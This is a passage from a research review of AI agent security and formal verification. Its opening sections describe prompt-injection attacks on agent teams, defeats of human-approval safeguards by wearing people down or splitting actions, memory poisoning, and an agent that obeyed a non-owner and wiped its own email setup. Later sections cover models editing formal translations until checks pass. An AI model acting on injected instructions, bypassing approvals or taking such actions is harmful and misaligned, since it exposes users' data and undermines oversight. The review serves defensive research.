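Garby and colleagues compared their agent, Randori, with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of them with its rules off and 37.5% with its rules on. Randori completed 65% to 75%, depending on the model, with its rules always on. The comparison favors Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and can make exceptions. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points because there are so few tasks.

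Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a fake one when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions the file contains. Randori's low attack success rate is also weaker evidence for labels than it seems, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call for, so planning in advance was enough to defeat it.

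### Secure agents in an insecure team

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as trusted. The messaging agent therefore planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

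The researchers prove that this problem affects any team of at least two agents in which one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data and users can ask any agent to pass on what its tools return. In every such team, some request will let untrusted data change what the team does, even if each agent is secure by itself.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values hidden from it. Multi-CaMeL refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, so the benchmark's attacks are probably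 weaker than those a determined attacker would devise.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL cut it by a further 3.2. The losses were 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.85 points for Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models. These figures reflect only the effect of fixing the plan in advance, because the researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive which data. The banking results suggest that those rules can also cause large losses.

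### Permissions defined by a game

Labels record only where data came from. In 2026, a group from ETH Zurich, Microsoft Research, the University of Washington and Georgetown University tried to define agent security more broadly, using the kind of security game cryptographers use for hash functions.

Their definition starts with a test *φ*, which takes a request, the surrounding material and the agent's result, and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if not. Suppose the agent produces an acceptable result with probability at least *p* when nobody interferes. In the game, an attacker supplies the request and the surrounding material, and wins if *φ* returns 0. The attacker's advantage is

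advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

If the agent gives unacceptable results 5% of the time without an attack and 30% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 0.25. For a secure agent, this advantage is close to zero against every efficient attacker.

The group also studied a way to enforce permissions with two AI systems. A "creative" system writes the agent's program, and a "boring" one lets the program run only if it can verify that the program follows a set of written rules. The group sketched a proof that if each system meets its own definition of security, the pair is secure too. This lets engineers analyse the two systems separately, as cryptographers do with the parts of a protocol.

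The difficulty is in evaluating *φ*, because no program can decide whether an answer is helpful or harmful in every situation. In the game for hash functions, by contrast, anyone can check whether the attacker has won. For example, an assistant that says your next meeting is the one after your current meeting is correct and harmless, but useless. The group accepts that nobody can write *φ* as a program, so the theorem shows how the security of the whole depends on its parts but provides no way to establish that a real checker is secure. A company can replace *φ* with exact rules, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, but the proof then doesn't cover harms that the rules omit.

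### Predictions and a year of attacks

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a list of ways agents might fail. The list was mostly a forecast, based on interviews and thinking through possible attacks. Microsoft revised it in June 2026, after its security testers had spent a year attacking deployed agents.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* confirms three of the original predictions. Testers most consistently got past the human approval step, either by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. Prompt injection was the most reliable way to gain access. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, where a single injected instruction enters the agent's long-term memory and affects later sessions. Microsoft says the year's findings also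 disproved some predictions, but the announcement does not identify them. It also gives no counts, and how often each failure appeared partly reflects what the testers chose to try.

The revision adds seven categories. Some refine old entries, while others, such as attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, had no real precedent in the first list. Comparing the new categories with FIDES's assumptions shows which ones its labels could address.

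| New category | What happens | In the FIDES model |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised supply chain | An outside plug-in or tool description contains instructions for the agent | Left out, because tool descriptions count as trusted |
| Plug-in abuse | A malicious tool server changes how the agent uses other tools | Left out if the attack is in a tool description, but covered if it is in a labelled result |
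| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools or its standing instructions | Left out, because these count as public |
| False claims between agents | An agent claims an identity or permission it does not have | Left out, because the model has only one agent |
| Goal hijacking | Text that looks like part of the task redirects the agent | Covered if the text has an untrusted label |
| Contaminated session | Data planted early on biases later steps | Covered, because the label stays with the conversation |
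| Visual attack | A screen shows the agent text that people don't notice | Covered if the screen counts as untrusted, though the agent can then do little |

When an agent breaks a label rule, the usual fallback is to ask a person for approval, but Microsoft's testers defeated this safeguard more often than any other. Labels could help by reducing the number of approval requests and by showing people where the data came from.

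A simpler failure is that agents obey the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers, and twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent she did not own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its owner's mail. A rule that treated her messages as untrusted would have blocked the reset. The team had not applied the recommended security settings, and aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

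### Flaws in the code around the model

An agent's software can also mishandle a correct answer from its model. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that use "System One" models, which return a quick decision with a probability instead of writing text. Developers use them for jobs such as deciding whether an agent may run a command. The first of these models appeared in September 2026, and by 26 November the researchers had collected 1,359 vulnerabilities from 523 code repositories.

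Only 35 of these involved untrusted text that the program treated as an instruction or reliable evidence. Another 202 sent sensitive data where it should not have gone, and 172 came from rules that the program enforced incompletely. In one home-automation program, a user asked to lock the front door. The model correctly chose the option described as "turn off or lock", but the program translated "turn off" into "unlock". In 77 cases, the program continued when the model gave no usable decision.

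These numbers may understate how common prompt injection is, because they cover flaws that people reported, mostly on GitHub, and ordinary coding errors may be easier to notice and describe. System One programs also aren't typical of all agents. But many of the flaws are of a kind that older methods can find. For example, a model checker could explore what happens when a decision never arrives, without a theory of how the language model works.

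Of the vulnerabilities, 34% were left without an effective repair. Developers began work on 1,089, but 198 of those remained exploitable even with the intended settings, and nobody tried to fix the other 270. Some developers knowingly left flaws in place. One program reviews a script before letting an agent run it, but another process can replace the script between the review and the run, which is the same kind of flaw as the double withdrawal. The developer did not fix it because the obvious remedy, having a person approve each script, would have stopped the agents from working unattended.

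## Experiments comparing formal models with other ways of finding flaws

Many of the flaws in System One programs were ordinary coding errors. A developer could look for them by writing tests, running a fuzzer, asking an AI agent to review the code, or building a formal model. The model usually takes the most work, so it matters whether it finds flaws that the other methods miss. Recent experiments on this question use AI agents because researchers can give an agent the same task 80 times with different instructions, which few companies would pay engineers to do. The results therefore depend on both the method and how well the agents use it.

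### One program, thirty sets of instructions

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu asked agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the Zstd file compression format from its published standard. Luu compared 26 instructions. One gave no guidance beyond the task, and most of the others named a method or tool, such as fuzzing, Lean 4, TLA+ or Alloy (a tool for checking models of designs). Four more groups of agents got longer guides, known as skills. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and recorded how often the finished program passed all the hidden tests.

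No method stood out. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and similar methods did slightly better on average than formal methods, and at the lower level results were mixed. Agents with no extra guidance did better than average, and agents whose only guidance was "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke, did about as well. In Anthropic's comparison of ways to find logic errors, a simple approach did best.

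The exact ranking means little, and Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. If half the runs in a group succeed, a score based on 80 runs has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and with 30 groups, some will rank near the top by luck. The agents' behavior is more informative than the ranking.

Agents told to use a formal method mostly relied on ordinary tests and proved things that had little to do with the likely bugs. In one proof with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against specifications, the agent assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a limit, then proved the same thing.

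One calculation in Zstd combines two bytes into a number:

byte1 + (256 × byte2) + 32,512

Many agents replaced the last plus sign with "or", which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever either has a 1. This matches addition only if the two numbers never have a 1 in the same place. When byte1 is 0 and byte2 is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the "or" version gives 32,512. The two versions agree for only 2 of the 256 possible values of byte2. Some agents had an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. It could have found a failing case at once if they had used it to compare their code with the correct formula. They used it to prove other facts about the calculation and still wrote the wrong code.

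In another run, Alloy produced a counterexample in which a number grew too large for 8 bits. The real program used 64 bits, so this overflow could not occur, but the agent added a safeguard against it anyway. Of the 160 agents told to use TLA+, 159 built a model, but Luu found no case in which the model led to a change in the program. Kani, a model checker that works on the Rust code itself, caught a serious bug in one of 160 runs.

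The agents used other methods badly too. Most fuzzing runs fed the program random bytes, which it rejected immediately. Agents generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and about half of those 10 found real bugs.

The experiment is good evidence that naming a formal method in the instructions did not help this agent with this kind of task. Luu got similar results with IMAP, an email protocol, using 40 runs for each version. The experiment is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the agents hardly applied them to the risky parts of the program. Zstd also lacks the competing processes and hostile messages that model checkers have handled well in cloud services and protocols. Luu had predicted, with 52% confidence, that formal methods would do no better than good testing, but had still expected them to be useful.

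### How little two methods can overlap

Luu's scores measure whether the finished program worked, but not whether one method caught bugs that another would have missed. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared the bugs caught by two tools that Google runs on V8, its JavaScript engine, though neither tool builds a formal model. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, generates JavaScript programs and usually starts testing new code within a few hours. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

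| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The leading tool changes from row to row. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned settings with little effect on security, so the second row excludes them. Fuzzilli often reported the same bug several times because the bug caused slightly different crashes, so the third row excludes most of its reports.

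The bugs the two tools reported overlapped by only 25%. Groß notes that this kind of count tends to underestimate overlap, presumably because developers may fix a bug before the second tool reaches it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Even then, a team that used only one tool would miss many vulnerabilities, so Groß recommends using both.

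A formal method could therefore be worth using even if it finds fewer bugs than a fuzzer, as long as it finds different ones. For example, Amazon's engineers used a formal model to find a 35-step failure in DynamoDB that reviews and testing had missed. But this is one case that the company chose to publish, and it does not show how often formal models find bugs that other methods miss.

### Formal specifications against plain-language reasoning

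Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, made a more direct comparison. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 incorrect. A language model received the contest problem and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A conventional tool then tried to prove that the program met it. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

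| Programs | Proof succeeded | Proof failed or specification was unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct | 126 | 374 |
| 903 incorrect | 33 | 870 |

A successful proof was useful evidence that a program was correct, since fewer than 4% of the incorrect programs got one. A failed proof was much weaker evidence of a bug, because three-quarters of the correct programs failed too. If we treat every failure as a sign of a bug, the method correctly classifies 25% of the correct programs and 96% of the incorrect ones, an average of about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

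Wang and colleagues report that a method called HoarePrompt predicted correctness better. It borrows its structure from formal methods, but a language model describes in plain English what must be true at each point in the program and then judges whether the program solves the problem. No tool checks that reasoning, so HoarePrompt cannot provide the guarantee that comes with a proof of a sound specification, though it may be the better way to decide which programs to examine.

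One of the contest problems shows why so many correct programs failed. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern that starts as one cell and grows by a ring at each step. The program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that same formula. The proof succeeded immediately, but it would also have succeeded for a wrong formula, because the specification repeats the code.

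When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it wrote a specification that followed the description:

- *r*(1) = 1
- *r*(*n*) = *r*(*n* − 1) + 4(*n* − 1)

This specification could expose a wrong formula, but the automatic tool could not complete the proof. A person can prove it in a line, since the formula gives 1 when *n* = 1, and going from *n* − 1 to *n* increases it by 2*n*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) = 4(*n* − 1), as the specification requires. The tool failed because it does not do induction automatically, so an expert with a proof assistant would have got a different result. Across the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's success rate was 37% when it saw only the code and 25% when it also saw the problem. A high rate of successful proofs can therefore be a sign of worse specifications.

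The 33 incorrect programs that passed are the greater security risk. In 27 cases the specification reproduced the program's mistake, and in 6 it was too weak to rule it out. Wang and colleagues judged that only 26% of the incorrect programs received a usable specification that matched the problem. The true figure may be higher, because their automatic check could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning and allowed only 30 seconds for each proof.

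### Four ways for a specification to be wrong

Researchers can measure a specification's faithfulness without a proof. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats the informal description and the formal specification as sets of acceptable inputs and outputs. The specification is faithful if the two sets are identical. It is too weak if it accepts something the description forbids, and too strict if it rejects something the description allows.

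Their example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Specification | Case that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|
| Each item in the list must be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The list can be in any order | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
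| The answer must be a position where the number occurs | Rejects the correct answer −1 when searching 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 for 24 |
| The answer may be any position where the number occurs | Accepts position 3 when searching the same list for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

A program could pass verification against the last of these specifications and still return the wrong position. A proof based on the specification that forbids repeated numbers doesn't cover lists with repeats, so it guarantees nothing about what the program does when an attacker supplies such a list.

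Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for specifications in Verus. They converted each specification into a program and ran it on test cases, including "hacks", which are inputs contestants had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models scored between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems they could solve correctly in code.

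An AI judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The tests miss some failures too. Adding more tests steadily lowered the scores, and the hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, examples can show that a specification is wrong but cover only a sample of a program's behaviour. The reported scores are therefore upper limits on how many specifications were faithful.

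### Translations that repair the mistake

For someone looking for flaws, the most dangerous translation error is one that turns a false statement into a true one, because it removes the flaw before the search begins. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and used a language model to make a false version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translation had changed the step's meaning. The Signal researchers used a similar principle when they planted bugs to test their theorems.

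The example that Tolmach and Klaus cite, in which 3^*x* = 5, comes from this work and was translated by Kimina, a model trained for the task. When the step correctly concluded that 3^(*x*+2) = 45, Kimina declared *x* to be a real number, which is faithful because the solution is about 1.465. It declared *x* to be a natural number only after the researchers changed 45 to 51. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so no value of *x* could refute the altered conclusion, and 3^(*x*+2) = 7 could be proved just as well. If Kimina had kept *x* as a real number, the value 1.465 would have refuted 3^(*x*+2) = 51. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by asking for a value of *x* that satisfies the assumptions.

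All four systems trained specially for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training the systems to produce provable Lean code. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made fewer silent corrections.

The benchmark can show that a translation is unfaithful, but a perfect score does not prove that the translations are faithful. A system could get one by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1, which would discard the content of the steps. The steps are also mathematical, and a model may make different mistakes when translating a program.

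The translation software can itself cause silent corrections. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejects such expressions, so the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which fixed the student's mistake even though the system's instructions were to preserve mistakes.

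### Statements that compile but mean something else

Lean's acceptance of a statement shows only that it is well formed. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set always reaches a maximum. In a faithful version, there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "every", the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*. This is trivially true, since *x* can be *y*. Lean accepts both versions, and both can be proved.

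In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often Lean accepts a translation that doesn't faithfully express the original statement. They gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. A translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. One agent, based on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and try out its translations. Lean accepted 87.2% of this agent's translations, but only 57.7% of all its translations also passed the judges, a gap of 29.5 percentage points. Human reviewers examined every rejected translation and confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of those points.

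Much of the gap came from letting the agent see Lean's error messages. This raised the share of statements that Lean accepted by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but raised the share that also satisfied the judges by only 27.2 points. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can end up with valid Lean code for a theorem other than the intended one.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same statements but no tools, and Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge for this test, accepted 83.3% for each model. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. Most of the others were good translations that the judge had misread, or translations of statements that were faulty in the textbook.

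The reason is partly arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *f* the share of good translations that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong translations that it accepts. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = *e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10%. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected translations are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that falls to 8%. So as models make fewer translation mistakes, a reviewer has to read more false alarms to find each one.

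These results may overstate how well the newer models perform. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and the same review process had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human reviewers. Nobody checked the newer models' accepted translations. Even so, the results are a reason not to apply the 57.7% figure, or the scores of other older models, to the best systems of late 2026.

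### Models that match the textbook instead of the code

A mathematical statement is short enough for a person to compare with its translation. A model of a working system is harder to check, because the code may run to thousands of lines. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, therefore compare the model with recordings of the system. The benchmark covers eleven systems, ranging from simple locks inside an operating system to databases spread over several machines. An AI system writes a TLA+ model of each, and software checks four things:

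- **Syntax:** whether the model is valid TLA+.
- **Execution:** whether a model checker can run it without errors.
- **Conformance:** whether the model allows the changes that the real system made.
- **Invariants:** whether the model satisfies rules that the system should obey.

To measure conformance, the researchers record the state of the real system before and after each action. The model checker then tries to make the same change in the model.

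*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* (SIGOPS, 2026), written by the benchmark's developers, reports results for newer language models. These models averaged 46% on conformance, the figure Tolmach and Klaus cite, and about 41% on invariants. The models did well on the simple locks and badly on the large distributed systems.

Claude Sonnet wrote a model of ZooKeeper, software that helps groups of servers coordinate, but the model handled votes incorrectly. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. If a server changes its vote in a later round, the real code replaces the old vote, while the model kept both. If a later step counts votes, the model can enter states that the real system never reaches, and a search may report an attack that would not work.

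The other mistake can cause a search of the model to miss flaws. When a real server receives a message from a later round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. Claude's model merged these two steps into a single condition and rejected any message from a later round. The model therefore lacked states that real servers pass through in every election, so searching it cannot find flaws that depend on those states. Trying the reported attacks on the real system, as Fang and colleagues did with household devices, would not reveal these flaws either.

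*SysMoBench* cannot compare a model with code that never ran during a recording, as happened with one operation on a lock. Five of its seven distributed systems are variations on reaching agreement or choosing a leader, according to a 2026 blog review, so the scores may not carry over to systems that do something else.

The 46% average is for language models that write a specification directly. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code and decide what to model, already do this well. Specula, an agent built for this work, got full scores for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. Specula's developers also created the benchmark, so a test on systems chosen by somebody else would be more convincing. That test would also need to count the flaws that the formal models reveal, since a formal model can match every recording of a system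 without revealing a new bug.

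## Flaws found in systems that had been proved secure

A system with a correct security proof can still have a flaw, because the model behind the proof may leave something out or rest on a false assumption. The best-known case is WPA2, for many years the usual protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic.

### What the Wi-Fi proof covered

When a phone joins a home Wi-Fi network, it and the router already share a secret that they derive from the password. They exchange four messages to agree on a new session key.

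| Message | Sender and receiver | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router to phone | A random number |
| 2 | Phone to router | A second random number, after which both sides can compute the session key |
| 3 | Router to phone | A separate key for messages to everyone on the network |
| 4 | Phone to router | Confirmation that message 3 arrived |

After replying to message 3, the phone installs the session key, which means it starts using the key to encrypt. The router installs the key when message 4 arrives.

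*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a separate formal proof for each part of this design. For the four messages, it proves that only the phone and the router learn the session key, and that an attacker can get them to complete the handshake only by passing on their messages faithfully.

The proof did not cover how the phone uses the key. Installing it sets a packet number to 0, and the phone adds 1 before sending each packet. From the key and the packet number, the phone computes a keystream, a sequence of random-looking numbers that it combines with the packet. This is secure only if the phone never uses the same keystream twice. Suppose it adds the keystream to the message digit by digit and drops any tens (WPA2 does something similar in binary):

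| Message | Keystream | What the phone sends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 1 | 7 3 9 | 9 8 0 |
| 4 4 6 | 7 3 9 | 1 7 5 |

An attacker who can guess the first message can read the second without the session key. Subtracting the first message from its ciphertext, 9 8 0, gives the keystream, and subtracting the keystream from the second ciphertext, 1 7 5, gives the second message.

### Installing the same key twice

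In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to make a device repeat a keystream:

1. The attacker imitates the router on another radio channel and passes on messages 1 to 3 between the phone and the real router.
2. The phone sends message 4 and installs the session key. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The phone sends its first packet, with packet number 1.
4. The router has not received message 4, so it sends message 3 again, as the Wi-Fi standard requires.
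5. The attacker passes this on. The phone installs the same key again, which resets the packet number to 0.
6. The phone's next packet has number 1 again, so it uses the same keystream as the packet in step 3.

The attacker could decrypt packets and, with two of WPA2's three encryption methods, also forge them. Android 6.0 had a worse flaw: when it received message 3 of the handshake again, it installed an all-zero key. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard, but a related attack on the group key worked against them.

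Keystreams could also repeat without an attacker if radio noise destroyed message 4. The developers of wpa_supplicant, a common Wi-Fi program for Linux, had noticed the all-zero key and fixed it in a newer version. They had considered only accidental loss of the message, so they did not treat the fix as urgent for security. Older versions kept the flaw.

The attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the session key stays secret and the attacker only passes on genuine messages. The proof did not model when a device installs its key, so it could not reveal that a device might install the same key twice. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure on condition that packet numbers never repeat, but the 2005 handshake proof did not establish that condition. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post about the attack, points out that people had studied the handshake and the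 encryption closely, but apparently not the connection between them.

### Models that include key installation

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed that a device should install each new session key only once. They used a model checker to prove that, with this change, a device always generates a new key between two installations. The check was correct, but it covered only the handshake. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), they reported that attackers could still cause some reinstallations by using Wi-Fi's sleep mode. A sleeping device misses changes to the group key, so the router sends it the current one when it wakes. Attackers could use this to make the device reinstall a group key and then accept old group messages again.

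Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reveal these attacks. They identified three simplifications in the 2005 proof:

- It did not model the properties of the encryption.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters, and assumed that this counter always increases.
- It treated each handshake as a straight sequence of steps, with no way to return to an earlier one.

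Any one of these would have hidden the original attack. The new model, written for the Tamarin tool, includes the handshakes, sleep mode, the packet numbers and the encryption. It also assumes that an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number learns the key. Real attackers usually gain less, so a proof that holds under this assumption also covers them.

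Without repairs, the model allows the 2017 attack. Cremers and colleagues then added two rules: a device must not reset the packet number of a key it is already using, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. With these rules, they proved that the session and group keys stay secret. The proof has about 70 intermediate steps, and Tamarin completed nearly all of them automatically in around two hours.

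The 2020 proof by Cremers and colleagues leaves open whether a repaired device can be made to reinstall a group key. It models the standard, so it does not cover flaws in products that depart from it. In one such flaw, Kr00k, Wi-Fi chips kept sending data after a device had disconnected.

### Fuzzing a verified library

The Wi-Fi flaw was in a protocol's design. When a proof is about a program's code, researchers can test the finished program and see whether any bugs they find are in the part the proof covers.

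*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes such a test in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not give up because the code was verified. The tester then asked the agent to attack the library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

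One flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. It stores this sum in 64 bits, so the sum wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more data than fits. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow by giving a false size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

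The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorem may explain only part of it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker can supply a malformed file. Lean also prevents many memory errors even in unverified code. To separate the effect of the proof from that of the language, someone would have to fuzz a similar Lean library that has no proofs.

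### Two earlier studies

Compiler research offers a better comparison, because the same tool tested verified and unverified compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

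CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. Its bugs were in the unverified part that first reads the source code. The researchers, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), say that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, they had tested its development version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation.

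*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read and tested the code over more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a server would carry out a repeated request only once |
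| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program when used with incompatible libraries |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

An attacker could exploit some of these bugs. Verdi separated requests with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside them, so a client could hide a second command in an item's name. The server answered both commands, and later requests received answers meant for earlier ones.

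In Chapar, the verified part assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but the connecting code used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could stop a server from ever showing later updates.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Many of the known bugs they analysed in mature unverified systems were in the protocols. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and because the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base.

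### Four causes

A specification can be wrong even if a computer has checked every step of the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. In a program for FrodoKEM, an encryption method, one function always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The proof succeeded, and the program passed the standard tests for that version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

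A specification also has to define which parts of a system are trusted. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if a specification puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, a proof based on it will rest on the same mistake. Writing a specification does at least force people to state where the boundary is, so reviewers can object to it.

An attacker may also be able to do more than the adversary model assumes. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core that researchers had proved to keep information confidential. The Spectre attack later showed that processors leak secrets when they guess which instructions come next and run them early, because this causes small timing differences that an attacker can measure.

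Böhme also describes how Bognar and colleagues studied two hardware designs for protecting a program's data from the rest of a device, both of which had security proofs. They identified nine assumptions, such as that a protected program can resume only once after an interruption, and found a way to exploit every one.

These two causes overlap. Böhme treats Spectre as a case of a missing property, because nobody had required seL4's timing to be independent of secrets. One could equally say that the adversary model left out an attacker with a precise clock.

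The simplest cause to recognise is that nobody verified part of the system. Unverified parts caused lean-zip's crash, the bugs in CompCert's front end and 11 of the 16 bugs in the 2017 study.

The fourth cause is a fault in the trusted base, such as the overflow in the Lean runtime. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports two more examples, from a verified engine that writes machine instructions while a program runs. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache, so a program that changes its instructions must keep the processor from running the old copies. The first version of the formal model had no such cache, and the proof failed when the developers added one. The model also assumed that all memory addresses were below 2³⁸.

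An AI agent had written the engine, and the formal model contained the same optimistic assumptions as the code. An agent based on a different language model found both bugs within minutes when the developers asked it to look for unrealistic assumptions.

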